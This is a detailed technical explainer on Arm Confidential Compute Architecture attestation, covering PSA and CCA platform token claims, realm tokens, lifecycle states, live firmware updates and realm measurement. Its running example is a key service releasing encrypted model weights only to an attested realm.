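# Arm CCA attestation tokens: how an Arm server proves what a confidential virtual machine runs on

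## What Arm attestation has to prove and who takes part

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a set of processor features and firmware for running virtual machines that the server's operator cannot read or alter. Arm calls such a virtual machine a realm. Through remote attestation, a realm proves to somebody elsewhere what software it contains and what kind of machine it runs on. This procedure produces a small signed file called the CCA token.

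A company that has trained a language model may want to run it on rented servers in someone else's data centre. It encrypts the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and copies the encrypted file to those servers. It keeps the key on its own premises, in a key service that releases it only to a particular virtual machine image the company built, and only if that image runs on a genuine Arm chip with its protections switched on. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer ships an encrypted model inside a device and releases the key once the device passes attestation. The possible attackers in that case include the customer.

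The key service must find out what software is in the virtual machine asking for the key, and what platform, meaning the chip and its firmware, that virtual machine runs on. Arm (2025), in its introduction to the architecture, says the workload's owner needs to know that the platform is real and not a simulation, that the workload loaded properly and without tampering, and that neither the platform nor the realm is in a debug state that could leak secrets.

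The key service cannot rely on the host, meaning the hypervisor and management software that runs the server, to report truthfully on the virtual machine. The host copied the image into memory, so it could have changed a few bytes and then reported the fingerprint of the original. It could also run the virtual machine inside an emulator, where it can inspect every byte, and claim that the emulator is a genuine chip. Even if the operator is honest, an intruder who takes over the hypervisor can send the same false answers. The key service therefore needs a statement from a component that the host cannot modify, signed with a key that the host cannot reach.

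### Four worlds on one processor

Arm processors with the older TrustZone extensions have two "worlds", Normal and Secure. A world is a security state of the processor together with a range of physical memory. The Realm Management Extension, the hardware part of CCA, adds a Realm world and a Root world.

| World | What runs there | Memory it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The host and ordinary virtual machines | Normal |
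| Secure | TrustZone's trusted operating system and its applications | Normal, Secure |
| Realm | Realms and the firmware that manages them | Normal, Realm |
| Root | The Monitor, which switches the processor between worlds | All four |

The hardware enforces these limits. A Granule Protection Table assigns each small block of physical memory to one of the four address spaces. After translating an address, the processor checks the result against this table and raises a fault if the current world has no right to that block. The table is in Root memory, so only Root code can change it, and even a hypervisor running at its highest privilege gets a fault if it tries to access a realm's memory. Devices cannot read realm memory by default either. To use an accelerator, a realm must first attest the device and then allow it access.

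The Secure world and realms cannot access each other. Chip and device makers put their own software in the Secure world, and without this separation a tenant would have to trust all of it.

### The host, the RMM and the HES

Arm (2025), in its guide to the CCA software stack, describes the design as separating the right of management from the right of access. The host keeps the right of management, so it decides when to create or destroy a realm, how much memory to give it and when to run it, but it cannot observe or change the realm's code, registers or data. CCA guarantees confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so the host can stop running the realm at any time, even just after a developer has released a key to it.

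The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) carries out the operations that would give the host access to a realm if the host performed them itself. It is firmware that runs in the Realm world at a higher privilege than the realms. When the host requests another page of memory for a realm, the RMM checks the request, the Monitor moves the page into the Realm address space, and the RMM adds it to the realm's page tables. These tables also keep realms out of one another's memory. The RMM measures each realm before it starts and answers realms' requests for tokens. It makes no scheduling decisions and emulates no complex devices, so it can be much smaller than a typical hypervisor and, Arm argues, easier to check for correctness.

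The RMM is small, but it can still have flaws. A serious flaw could expose every realm on the machine, so an outsider needs to know exactly which RMM is running. The RMM's own report isn't enough, because a tampered version would report the fingerprint of the good one.

That job falls to the Hardware Enforced Security subsystem (HES), an isolated part of the chip. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, set out how it works. While the server boots, the main bootloader measures each piece of firmware, the RMM included, and writes the results to the HES. Later, when the RMM asks, the HES combines those measurements with the chip's identity and current state and signs them with the platform key. It measures no realms. (Their text is an individual Internet-Draft and work in progress, not an IETF standard. Version 03 expired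 on 3 September 2026, and no version 04 had appeared by early December.)

The HES is the platform's root of trust, so it has to be trusted without proof because nothing beneath it could verify it. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in PCs, collects no measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them, so the two together do the attesting. The same reasoning applies to the HES and the bootloader that writes to it. If the earliest boot code supplies false measurements, the HES will still sign them.

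### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary also comes from Birkholz and colleagues, in RFC 9334. An attester produces evidence about itself, meaning a set of claims for someone else to appraise. In the example, the server is the attester and the CCA token is the evidence. Frost and his co-authors class the server as a "layered" attester with two layers. The HES reports on the platform, and the RMM reports on the realm.

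A verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. To do so, it needs reference values and endorsements from outside the server. It compares the claims against the reference values, such as the fingerprint of an approved firmware release. An endorsement is a secure statement in which an endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for what the attester can do. A chip vendor might endorse a public key by stating that the matching private key exists only inside one of its chips.

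The relying party is whoever acts on the attestation result, in this case the key service. It applies its own policy, separate from the verifier's, and may still refuse a realm that the verifier has passed. For example, the realm could be intact and running on a genuine chip with current firmware, but in a data centre with which the developer has no contract. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of an enterprise that may not want every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer on its network, only the ones it owns.

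Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "background-check" model, the realm sends its token to the key service, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. In the "passport" model, the realm sends the token directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that to the key service. One organisation may also run the verifier and the key service as a single program.

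### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 32-byte value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the input. In attestation, a measurement is usually the hash of something as it was when the machine loaded it.

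Hash extension folds a series of measurements into one stored value. The machine joins the old value and the new measurement end to end, hashes the pair and keeps the result:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining end to end. In a toy version, the new value is the remainder when 31 times the old value plus the measurement is divided by 97. Starting from 0, the measurements 5 and then 8 give the values 5 and then 66, while 8 and then 5 give 8 and then 59. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. With a real hash function, software that has added an unwanted entry has no practical way to bring the value back to the expected one.

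Each platform firmware measurement starts at zero and can only be extended, so according to Frost and colleagues the reported value for a component is H(0 || H(component)). If a firmware vendor publishes the plain hash of a file, the verifier has to compute H(0 || hash) before comparing it with the token. If the platform can update firmware without a reboot, each update may extend the value again, and the verifier then has to replay a log of the updates to reproduce it.

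A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the hash to be signed is 2, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The signer raises 2 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 29. The checker raises 29 to the power 3, takes the remainder after division by 33 and gets 2 back. If somebody altered the message so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. This is the RSA scheme with numbers too small to offer any security, but larger numbers make it hard to work out the private key from the public one.

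The verifier still has to know whose public key it holds. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, and certificates can form a chain. For example, a chip vendor's root key signs a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key signs one for the key in each chip. A verifier that stores only the vendor's root public key can then verify the key of any chip from that factory by checking each signature in the chain. CCA permits such chains, but in its reference design an endorser delivers each platform's public key directly to the verifier.

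None of this stops a dishonest host from replaying an old token, perhaps one from before somebody tampered with the machine. The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable value used only once. If the key service sends 64 random bytes at ten o'clock and the same bytes come back inside the signed token, the token was signed after ten o'clock. The nonce gives little information about the age of the measurements, because the bootloader may have measured the firmware weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call the indication of time "rough".

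### The token format: CBOR, COSE and EAT

CCA tokens use the Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR), a compact binary relative of the text format JSON. In *Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)*, Bormann and Hoffman (2020) explain that the first byte of every item gives its type and either a small value or a length. In hexadecimal, the number 10 is the single byte 0a, and 500 is 19 01 f4, where 19 means that a two-byte integer follows. Unlike JSON, CBOR can hold raw bytes, which suits hashes and keys.

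The signature goes on with COSE, a standard for signing and encrypting CBOR data. Its envelope for a single signer, COSE_Sign1, is a list of four items. Here is a miniature one, with notes between slashes:

```
18([
  h'a10126',       / protected header: algorithm = ES256 /
  {},              / unprotected header: empty /
  h'a2             / payload: a map with two entries /
    0a 48 0102030405060708    / label 10: an 8-byte nonce /
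    19095b 193000',           / label 2395: the value 0x3000 /
  h'...'           / signature, 64 bytes /
])
```

Tag 18 marks a COSE_Sign1 message, and ES256 is a common elliptic-curve signature algorithm. Label 2395 holds the platform's lifecycle state, where 0x3000 means "secured". The whole message is 91 bytes long.

Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* specifies exactly which bytes the signature covers. These include the protected header and the payload but not the unprotected header, which anybody on the path can therefore rewrite without invalidating the signature. Even when the signature is valid, the application must check that the key belongs to the expected signer and that this signer has the authority to make the statement.

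The payload above is a claims set. A claim is a piece of information asserted about a subject, and consists of a value and a name or number that identifies it. A signed claims set that describes the state and characteristics of a device or a piece of software is an Entity Attestation Token (EAT). *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines EAT as a general framework. It allows JSON or CBOR and many signature algorithms, and by default requires hardly any claims, so two products could both follow it and still be unable to process each other's tokens.

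A profile fixes choices that are otherwise left open, such as the encoding, the required claims and how to find the right key, for one use. The token carries a claim naming its profile. The current CCA draft uses "tag:arm.com,2024:cca_platform#2.0.0" for the platform token and "tag:arm.com,2024:realm#2.0.0" for the realm token. The draft's request for registered content types still lists the older 1.0.0 names.

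Lundblade and colleagues call a profile "partial" if it lets the sender pick a signature algorithm that the receiver is not required to support, and they forbid the profile claim from naming a partial profile. The CCA draft recommends common algorithms but does not require any, so on a strict reading its profile looks partial. In practice, a verifier has to find out which algorithm a given chip uses before it can be sure it can read that chip's tokens.

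### From PSA to CCA

CCA attestation builds on the PSA token, Arm's existing attestation token for small connected devices, which is named after its Platform Security Architecture and specified in RFC 9783. The PSA token is a single signed set of claims about one device and its firmware, which suits a sensor or a meter that runs the same firmware between updates. On a server, tenants start and stop virtual machines far more often than the underlying firmware changes, so CCA keeps a PSA-like record for the platform and adds a separate one for each realm. In the draft by Frost and colleagues, the platform token reuses several of PSA's registered claim numbers, including 2395, and the guidance for verifiers still refers in places to a "PSA Verifier".

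## The platform token and the PSA token it grew from

Arm's security model for CCA (2021) gave the PSA token's format as an example of a standard format that CCA tokens could use. Eight of the platform token's fourteen claims now have the same numbers as claims in the PSA token, but five of those eight differ in value or meaning. A verifier written for one token can therefore misread the other.

### What a PSA token contains

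*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) defines the PSA token. It appeared in June 2025 as RFC 9783, an Independent Submission, which is a kind of RFC published outside the IETF's own process. It is not a standard. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2026) lists one verified correction, which replaces the undefined term "epoch handle" with "Epoch ID" (a periodically changing value that can stand in for a nonce). The correction does not change any claims.

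A PSA device has a secure side, which runs trusted code such as cryptography and secure storage, and a non-secure side, which runs the operating system and applications. At boot, the main bootloader measures the software it loads, then stores the results in secure memory. When a program requests a token, the Initial Attestation Service on the secure side reads those results, formats them as claims and signs them with the device's Initial Attestation Key.

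"Initial" refers to the early stages of boot. The measurements cover the root of trust, any security services the device maker has built on it, and the loader for ordinary applications. The specification doesn't cover anything that starts later, so a maker who wants to measure it has to define custom claims.

Seven claims are mandatory:

- The nonce (label 10) is 32, 48 or 64 bytes long and holds the verifier's challenge.
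- The profile (265) is a fixed text string, "tag:psacertified.org,2023:psa#tfm".
- The Instance ID (256) is 33 bytes long. It consists of the byte 01 and a 32-byte identifier of the device's signing key.
- The Implementation ID (2396) is 32 bytes long and identifies the hardware design of the root of trust. The manufacturer chooses its format, which could be a serial number or a database key.
- The lifecycle (2395) is a number for the device's current state, such as "secured" or "decommissioned".
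- The client ID (2394) is a number for the part of the device that asked for the token.
- The software components claim (2399) lists the measured software.

Another three claims are optional. A verification service indicator (2400) is a hint about where to have the token checked. A boot seed (268) is an 8- to 32-byte value that the device creates at each boot, so a verifier can tell whether two tokens come from the same boot session. A certification reference (2398) identifies an entry in the PSA certification database by a thirteen-digit product number and a five-digit version number.

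Software on both the secure and non-secure sides of the device can request a token. The token's client ID is negative for a non-secure caller and positive for a secure one, and zero is not allowed. Suppose a payment service on the secure side attests itself to a bank, and malware infects the non-secure operating system. The malware can request a genuine token that contains the bank's nonce, but the device will put a negative client ID in it. If the bank's verifier doesn't check the client ID, it will accept the malware's token as the payment service's.

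Tschofenig and colleagues also forbid a device from giving its token to an untrusted challenger. Otherwise, an attacker who receives a verifier's challenge could forward it to a genuine device and return that device's token as its own.

A PSA device with a public and private key pair signs its token using COSE_Sign1. A device with a symmetric key instead uses COSE_Mac0, which attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that only holders of the same secret key can compute. The verifier then needs a copy of the device's secret key, and anyone who steals that copy can forge tokens. Tschofenig and colleagues advise against MACs because of the cost of managing such keys.

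Tschofenig and colleagues also define two levels of profile. The baseline profile leaves the choice of algorithm open, which makes it a partial profile in the EAT specification's terms. The full profile, TFM, is named after Trusted Firmware-M, the reference firmware for PSA devices. It requires receivers to accept three signature algorithms (ES256, ES384 and ES512) and three MAC algorithms, and senders to use one of the six. The CCA draft rules out MACs but has no equivalent of TFM's list of algorithms.

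Some devices may still use an older draft of the PSA token, which took its claim numbers from a private range. In those tokens, the lifecycle claim is number −75002 instead of 2395. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend that verifiers accept both versions until the devices have had time to upgrade.

### The platform token, claim by claim

The IETF's file listing dates version 04 of the CCA draft to 7 September 2026, four days after version 03 expired. The claims below come from version 03, by Frost and colleagues. The draft is still a work in progress, and version 04 may differ in detail.

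| Claim | Label | Size or type | Meaning | Compared with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 265 | Text, 35 bytes | Names the rules that the token follows | Changed: different value |
| Nonce | 10 | 32, 48 or 64 bytes | In the reference design, a hash of the public half of the realm attestation key, which ties the two tokens together | Changed: PSA puts the verifier's challenge here |
| Instance ID | 256 | 33 bytes | Identifies the platform key | Inherited |
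| Implementation ID | 2396 | 32 bytes | Identifies the platform design | Inherited |
| Client ID | 2394 | Integer, always 1 | Identifies the part of the platform that asked for the token | Changed: PSA allows any number except 0 |
| Security lifecycle | 2395 | Integer from 0x0000 to 0x60ff | Gives the platform's current state | Changed: same codes, but the debug states differ |
| Software components | 2399 | List of one or more entries | Measures the platform's firmware and its configuration | Changed: measurements are extended hashes |
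| Verification service | 2400 | Text, optional | Suggests where to have the token checked | Inherited |
| Platform config | 2401 | Bytes, any length | Describes hardware options such as memory protection | New |
| Hash algorithm ID | 2402 | Text | Names the algorithm behind the extended measurements | New |
| Manufacturing config | 2403 | Bytes, any length, optional | Records production phases and tests | New |
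| Platform extension | 2404 | List, optional | Identifies components added while the platform runs, such as memory devices | New |
| Boot-key hashes | 2405 | List, optional | Identifies the public keys on which secure boot rests | New |
| Peer signers | 2406 | Bytes, any length, optional | Identifies other roots of trust on the same platform | New |

Nine of these claims are mandatory. The platform token has no equivalent of the PSA token's certification reference, but a verifier can use the Implementation ID to look up whether anyone has certified the design. The platform token also has no equivalent of the boot seed, so its profile offers no dedicated way to tell whether a server has rebooted between two tokens.

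The shared claim numbers may soon have two names each. RFC 9783 registered 2395 as "psa-security-lifecycle" with IANA, which keeps the registry of claim numbers. The CCA draft contains a request for IANA to list the same number as "arm-platform-security-lifecycle", and similar requests for 2396, 2399 and 2400.

The only valid client ID in CCA is 1, which stands for the Realm Management Security Domain, the part of the platform that contains the RMM. A platform token requested by any other part of the machine would not satisfy the profile.

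The verification service claim typically holds a web address. A relying party often has no key to check the token's signature, so it must treat the address as something an attacker could have written. Frost and colleagues assume that the relying party already has a list of verifiers it trusts and uses the address only to pick one of them. If it contacted verifiers outside that list, an attacker could give the address of their own verifier and have it approve any token.

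Each vendor decides how to encode the manufacturing claim. According to Arm's security model, a verifier might want this information because a vendor may make some chips in a non-secured state for testing and development, or adapt some to a particular customer or market, for example to meet local cryptography standards.

The draft's sample platform token has ten claims, lists thirteen firmware components and is 1,522 bytes long, including a 96-byte signature. Its values are placeholders. For example, the Implementation ID is the first 32 bytes of a program file for x86-64 processors, not Arm ones.

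### Lifecycle states and debugging

The lifecycle claim is a 16-bit number. The upper byte gives the state, and the lower byte is free for the vendor's use. In the sample token, the claim is 12291, or 0x3003 in hexadecimal. The upper byte, 0x30, means "secured", and the lower byte, 0x03, has a meaning known only to the vendor.

| Code | State | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 | Unknown | Invalid; must never occur |
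| 0x1000 | Assembly and test | The maker locks the device down and moves it to provisioning |
| 0x2000 | Security provisioning | A second lockdown moves it to secured |
| 0x3000 | Secured | Normal operation, until somebody starts debugging or retires the platform |
| 0x4000 | Realm manager debug | Can return to secured |
| 0x5000 | Recoverable root debug | Can return to secured, or end in decommissioning |
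| 0x6000 | Decommissioned | Final |

Each code in the table stands for a range of 256 values, so 0x3000 covers everything up to 0x30ff.

A debug state is recoverable if the platform can return to normal operation afterwards. According to Frost and colleagues, debugging in the Realm Management Security Domain is always recoverable. Debugging in the Root world is recoverable on a platform with an HES, which reports it as 0x5000. Without an HES, it is usually not recoverable, and the platform then reports itself as decommissioned. Frost and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the HES keeps important secrets away from the main processor, where a debugger with Root access could otherwise read them.

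The draft's summary table contradicts this account by labeling the 0x4000 state "Non-Recoverable CCA Platform Debug". The label is almost certainly a mistake, because the text describes the state as recoverable and the state diagram has an arrow from it back to secured. The formal definition names the state "non-platform-rot-debug", where "rot" is short for root of trust, so the name means debugging of something other than the platform's root of trust. Whoever wrote the label seems to have attached the "non" to the wrong word.

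The mistake probably came from the PSA token. The corresponding table by Tschofenig and colleagues labels the 0x4000 state "Non-Recoverable PSA RoT Debug", although its formal name is "non-psa-rot-debug". The PSA diagram is less clear-cut than the CCA one because it shows two ways out of the state, a recoverable one back to secured and a non-recoverable one to decommissioned. The single verified erratum does not concern the table. Anyone who writes a CCA verifier should follow the text and check the table in version 04 before copying any label from it. A verifier that relied on the label might permanently reject a server because an engineer had once debugged the RMM.

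A verifier should also treat the 0x4000 code differently in the two tokens. On a PSA device, Tschofenig and colleagues allow a verifier to trust the token's contents in this state as well as in the secured state, because the debugging is outside the root of trust and the code that measures and signs is still intact. On a CCA platform the HES is also intact in this state, so a verifier has good reason to believe the platform token. But the token describes a machine on which a debugger may be able to read realm memory. The key service in the earlier example should therefore withhold the model's decryption key until the platform is back at 0x3000.

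### Measuring one piece of firmware

Each entry in the software components list describes one piece of firmware or one set of configuration data. The entry for the RMM in the sample token looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  1: "RMM",              / role of the component /
  2: h'a1fb50e6...',     / measurement /
  5: h'53787963...',     / who signed the component /
  6: "sha-256"           / hash algorithm /
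}
```

Only the measurement and the signer are mandatory. The signer's identifier is typically a hash of the public key that verifies the component's signature. Attribute 4 can hold a version string. Attribute 6 overlaps with the token's separate hash algorithm claim, and version 03 has no rule for when the two disagree.

The roles are free text in CCA. The prefixes in the sample follow the naming of Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source reference firmware for Arm's larger processors. "AP" stands for the application processor, "SCP" for the system control processor and "RSE" for the Runtime Security Engine, Arm's own subsystem that does the job of the HES. According to the Trusted Firmware-A document *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)*, the engine stores each measurement with a description of the image and the name of the algorithm.

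To check the RMM's entry, a verifier starts from the RMM image that the vendor released and repeats the platform's calculation:

```
h  = SHA-256(RMM image)              the plain hash, 32 bytes
m  = SHA-256(32 zero bytes || h)     the value in the token
```

If m equals the measurement in the token, the platform started that image. The draft writes the starting value as "0", which most naturally means a string of zero bytes as long as the hash. The chip and the verifier must interpret it the same way, because a single zero byte would give a different result.

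A PSA token would contain the hash h for the same image, because the specification defines the PSA measurement as a hash of the component at startup, with no extension step. Both tokens put the value under attribute 2 of claim 2399, so a verifier that applied the PSA rule to a CCA token would reject good firmware.

### Updating firmware without a reboot

A reboot stops every realm on a server, which gives operators a reason to postpone firmware updates. Arm's *Live Firmware Activation specification* (2025), still in beta, defines how a running system can switch to new firmware without rebooting. *TF-RMM Live Firmware Activation (design update)* (Mathew, 2025) presents a design for replacing the RMM in this way. *BL31 LFA Design* (Powell and Badarkhe, May 2026) does the same for BL31, the part of Trusted Firmware-A that runs in the Root world.

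A live update extends the measurement a second time:

```
m_new = SHA-256(m || SHA-256(new RMM image))
```

The value now depends on which firmware ran before. Suppose a toy hash computes each extension as the remainder when 31 × old value + 7 × measurement + 5 is divided by 97. Suppose also that the old RMM has the plain hash 40 and the new one has 13.

| What happened to the server | Calculation | Value in the token |
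|---|---|---|
| Booted with the old RMM | 7 × 40 + 5 = 285 | 91 |
| Then updated live to the new RMM | 31 × 91 + 7 × 13 + 5 = 2917 | 7 |
| Booted with the new RMM instead | 7 × 13 + 5 = 96 | 96 |

Two servers that now run the same RMM have the values 7 and 96. A verifier that has only 96 as a reference value would reject the server that received its update live. It could store one for every possible update history, but the number of histories grows quickly. If a vendor has issued ten releases and operators may skip some of them but never go back, this one component has 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible values.

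This is why the verifier needs the log of updates, which Frost and colleagues call the Firmware Activity Log. In the toy case, it would list 40 and then 13. Replaying both steps gives 7, which matches the signed value, so the verifier knows the log is complete and can check each entry against its list of approved releases. The log doesn't need its own signature for this purpose, because if a dishonest host deleted the entry for the old RMM, the replay would give 96 instead of the signed value.

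The verifier can also use the log to see what the machine has run since its last boot. If the old RMM had a serious flaw, an attacker might have exploited it before the update, and the effects might have carried over to the new version. A cautious policy could require a fresh boot after such an update, but this would cause the downtime that live activation was supposed to avoid.

Version 03 of the draft marks the handling of the log as still to be written, and none of the fourteen claims contains the log. A platform that supports live updates therefore has to send the log to the verifier another way.

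### The platform config claim

Firmware measurements give no direct information about the hardware's options. Two servers could run identical firmware while one encrypts its memory more thoroughly than the other. The platform config claim (2401) is there to record such differences. Frost and colleagues expect it to cover five properties:

- whether each of the four physical address spaces has its own encryption
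- whether the chip supports Memory Encryption Contexts (MEC), which allow separate encryption keys for different realms
- the level of memory protection
- whether realms can use devices attached to the server
- whether realms can also use devices that share memory coherently with the processor

The memory protection level matters most against an attacker with physical access. The Granule Protection Table stops hostile software, but not a technician who attaches a probe to the memory modules. The draft lists four levels with brief descriptions, and the last column below explains what they imply.

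| Level | Protection | What an attacker with access to the memory modules can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Read and change the contents |
| L1 | Encryption only | Change the encrypted data without the processor noticing |
| L2 | Encryption and integrity | Put back an old copy of the data that was valid when recorded |
| L3 | Protection against replay as well | None of the above |

Suppose a realm stores a counter of failed password attempts, and an attacker records the encrypted memory while the counter is at 0. After a few wrong guesses, the attacker writes the recorded data back. At L2, the old data still passes the integrity check because the processor produced it, so the counter returns to 0. At L3, the processor detects that the data is out of date.

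L0 does not fit easily with the first property on the list, encryption for each address space. The draft notes that all systems with the Realm Management Extension will require it. If that means every such system must encrypt its memory, none should be at L0. Version 03 does not explain when L0 would apply.

A company that rents servers for its model might reasonably want a rule such as "release the key only at L2 or higher". Such a rule is hard to write for more than one kind of chip because each vendor decides how to lay out the claim's bytes. The sample token contains the four bytes CF CF CF CF, which nobody can decode without the vendor's documentation.

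Under two invented layouts, the byte CF (11001111 in binary) gives different memory protection levels. Vendor A stores the level in the two lowest bits, which are 11, or L3. Vendor B stores it in the fifth and sixth bits from the right, which are 00, or L0.

The draft partly solves this by letting a reference value come with a bitmask that marks which bits to compare. The mask would be 03 for vendor A and 30 for vendor B. A verifier can then check that a chip matches its own vendor's reference value without comparing unrelated settings. The mask does not identify a pair of bits as a protection level or show that 11 is better than 10. To interpret the bits, the verifier needs each vendor's documentation and a separate rule for each layout, and it must use the Implementation ID or the profile to choose the right rule.

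### One chip, two tokens

The platform token reuses PSA's numbers, but it is not just a PSA token with a few extra claims, and a PSA token from an Arm server does not prove that a realm is safe. A hypothetical chip that can produce both tokens shows why. Its Secure world offers a PSA attestation service to other software, and its HES signs platform tokens for the RMM. Both tokens list the same piece of boot firmware, and the key service has sent out a 64-byte nonce.

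| Claim | PSA token | CCA platform token |
|---|---|---|
| Profile (265) | tag:psacertified.org,2023:psa#tfm | tag:arm.com,2024:cca_platform#2.0.0 |
| Nonce (10) | The key service's nonce | Hash of the RMM's public key |
| Client ID (2394) | Negative or positive, depending on the caller | 1 |
| Lifecycle (2395) | 0x3003 | 0x3003 |
| Boot firmware, in 2399 | H(component) | H(0 \|\| H(component)) |
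| Platform config (2401) | Absent | Present |

Now suppose the server's operator is dishonest. It starts the developer's image as an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the host can read, and forwards the key service's nonce to the PSA service. The PSA service returns a genuine token. It has a valid signature, the right nonce and the state "secured", and it lists approved firmware. Its claims may all be true, but it contains no measurement of the developer's image, and the server may not be running any realms. If the key service accepted the token, the operator would get the key to the model.

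Several obvious checks would not reliably catch this. The nonce is correct because PSA allows the 64 bytes that the key service sends. A negative client ID would reveal the swap, but a service in the Secure world could make the request for the host, and PSA allows that service to have the client ID 1, which in a CCA token stands for the Realm Management Security Domain. The signature would reveal the swap only if the vendor uses different keys for the two tokens, and neither specification requires that for a chip that produces both.

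A CCA verifier should tell the two tokens apart by reading the profile claim (265) first and rejecting any profile it was not expecting. The other claim numbers have a definite meaning only once the verifier knows which profile applies. The verifier can also recognize a PSA token because it lacks claims 2401 and 2402, which CCA makes mandatory, and the second part for the realm that a CCA token always has.

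The opposite mix-up is easier to make and less dangerous. A platform token contains all seven claims that PSA makes mandatory, and under both specifications a receiver is not supposed to fail on claims it does not understand. A PSA verifier that ignored the profile could therefore read the whole platform token without an error. It would then look for its own challenge under label 10, find the hash of a key there and reject the token. Even if that check passed, the firmware measurements would not match.

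A correct platform token alone is not enough for the key service. It identifies the chip design, the platform key, the lifecycle state and the RMM that isolates the realms, but the HES does not measure the image inside a realm. The same platform token could therefore accompany a realm that contains the developer's image or an attacker's. The image's measurements are in the realm token.

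## The realm token

The realm token, which the RMM creates on request, contains two kinds of measurement. The Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) covers the memory and settings that the host gave the realm before it started. The four Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) cover whatever the realm's software records after that.

### The claims

These labels and sizes also come from version 03 of the work-in-progress draft by Frost and colleagues.

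| Claim | Label | Size or type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 10 | 64 bytes | The verifier's challenge |
| Profile | 265 | Text, 28 bytes, optional | Names the rules that the token follows |
| Personalisation value | 44235 | 64 bytes | A value that the host supplied when it created the realm |
| Hash algorithm ID | 44236 | Text | Names the algorithm behind the RIM and the REMs |
| Public key | 44237 | Bytes that encode a COSE key | The public half of the key that signs this token |
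| RIM | 44238 | 32, 48 or 64 bytes | Measures the realm as it was before it started |
| REMs | 44239 | List of four values, each 32, 48 or 64 bytes | Record what software in the realm has measured since |
| Public key hash algorithm ID | 44240 | Text | Names the algorithm that hashes the public key for the platform token |
| Memory encryption policy | 44243 | Text, "shared" or "private" | Probably shows whether the realm has its own memory encryption key |

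The profile is the only optional claim in the realm token. If it is omitted, the profile in the platform token should cover both tokens. The draft's sample realm token is 601 bytes long, including a 96-byte signature. Its personalisation value is a sentence about a fox and 13 lazy dogs, cut off at 64 bytes.

The draft's formal definition and its sample both include the memory encryption policy, but no text explains its two values, "private" and "shared". They probably refer to Memory Encryption Contexts, one of the options in the platform config claim. "Private" would then mean that a realm has its own key, and "shared" that other realms use the same key. Version 1.0 of the RMM specification, which Arm prepared for release in 2024, lacks this claim and has an older profile name, "tag:arm.com,2023:realm#1.0.0".

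### How the RMM builds the RIM

The host builds a realm by sending the RMM a series of commands, and the RMM updates the RIM as it carries them out. In version 1.0 of Arm's specification, construction involves five kinds of step:

1. **Create the realm.** The host supplies a set of parameters. The RMM copies seven of them into a blank structure: the feature flags, the size of the realm's address space, the vector length, the numbers of breakpoints, watchpoints and performance counters, and the hash algorithm. The hash of this structure is the first RIM value.
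2. **Declare memory.** The host marks ranges of the realm's address space as RAM. Each change extends the RIM.
3. **Load memory.** The host names a page of its own memory and an address inside the realm. The RMM copies the page into protected memory, hashes the copy and extends the RIM.
4. **Create virtual processors.** If a processor is ready to run, the RMM hashes its starting registers, its program counter (the address of its first instruction) and its flags, and extends the RIM with the result.
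5. **Activate the realm.** The realm can now run, and nothing can change the RIM any more.

For each extension, the RMM fills in a small record called a measurement descriptor and hashes it. The descriptor contains its own type and length, the current RIM and the details of the step. In outline, with R for the successive values of the RIM:

```
R0 = H(seven parameters)
R1 = H(memory descriptor:    R0, address range)
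R2 = H(page descriptor:      R1, address, flags, H(page))
R3 = H(page descriptor:      R2, next address, flags, H(next page))
...
Rn = H(processor descriptor: previous value, H(registers, program counter, flags))
```

A page is 4 KB, so a 64 MB image takes 16,384 steps, one per page. The RMM hashes its own protected copy of each page, so the host cannot swap the contents between the measurement and the load.

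The program counter matters because a host could load the right software but start it in the wrong place. For example, it could start a boot loader just after the instructions that check the kernel's signature. All the pages would be correct, but the RIM would differ from the expected value.

### Which host choices change the RIM

| The host's choice | Does it change the RIM? |
|---|---|
| The contents of a measured page | Yes |
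| The address of a page inside the realm | Yes |
| The order of the construction steps | Yes |
| Loading a page without measuring its contents | Yes, but the contents themselves have no effect |
| The hash algorithm, address-space size or number of breakpoints | Yes |
| The starting registers and program counter of a processor that is ready to run | Yes |
| Adding a virtual processor that is not yet ready to run | No |
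| The personalisation value | No |
| Which physical pages hold the realm and its page tables | No |
| Adding blank memory after activation | No |

The host can load a page without measuring its contents by changing a flag in the load command. The RMM then puts zeros where the page's hash would go. The flag and the address still enter the RIM, so the host can't secretly skip measuring a page the owner expects to be measured. If the owner has agreed to an unmeasured page, the host can put anything in it, so the realm's software should treat its contents as untrusted input.

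Extra processors that aren't ready to run are less of a risk than they may seem. A processor already running in the realm has to switch each of them on, and it chooses the address where the new one starts. The host can't use them to run code from an address of its own choice. (If the measured pages include a table that lists the processors, adding one will change the RIM through that table.)

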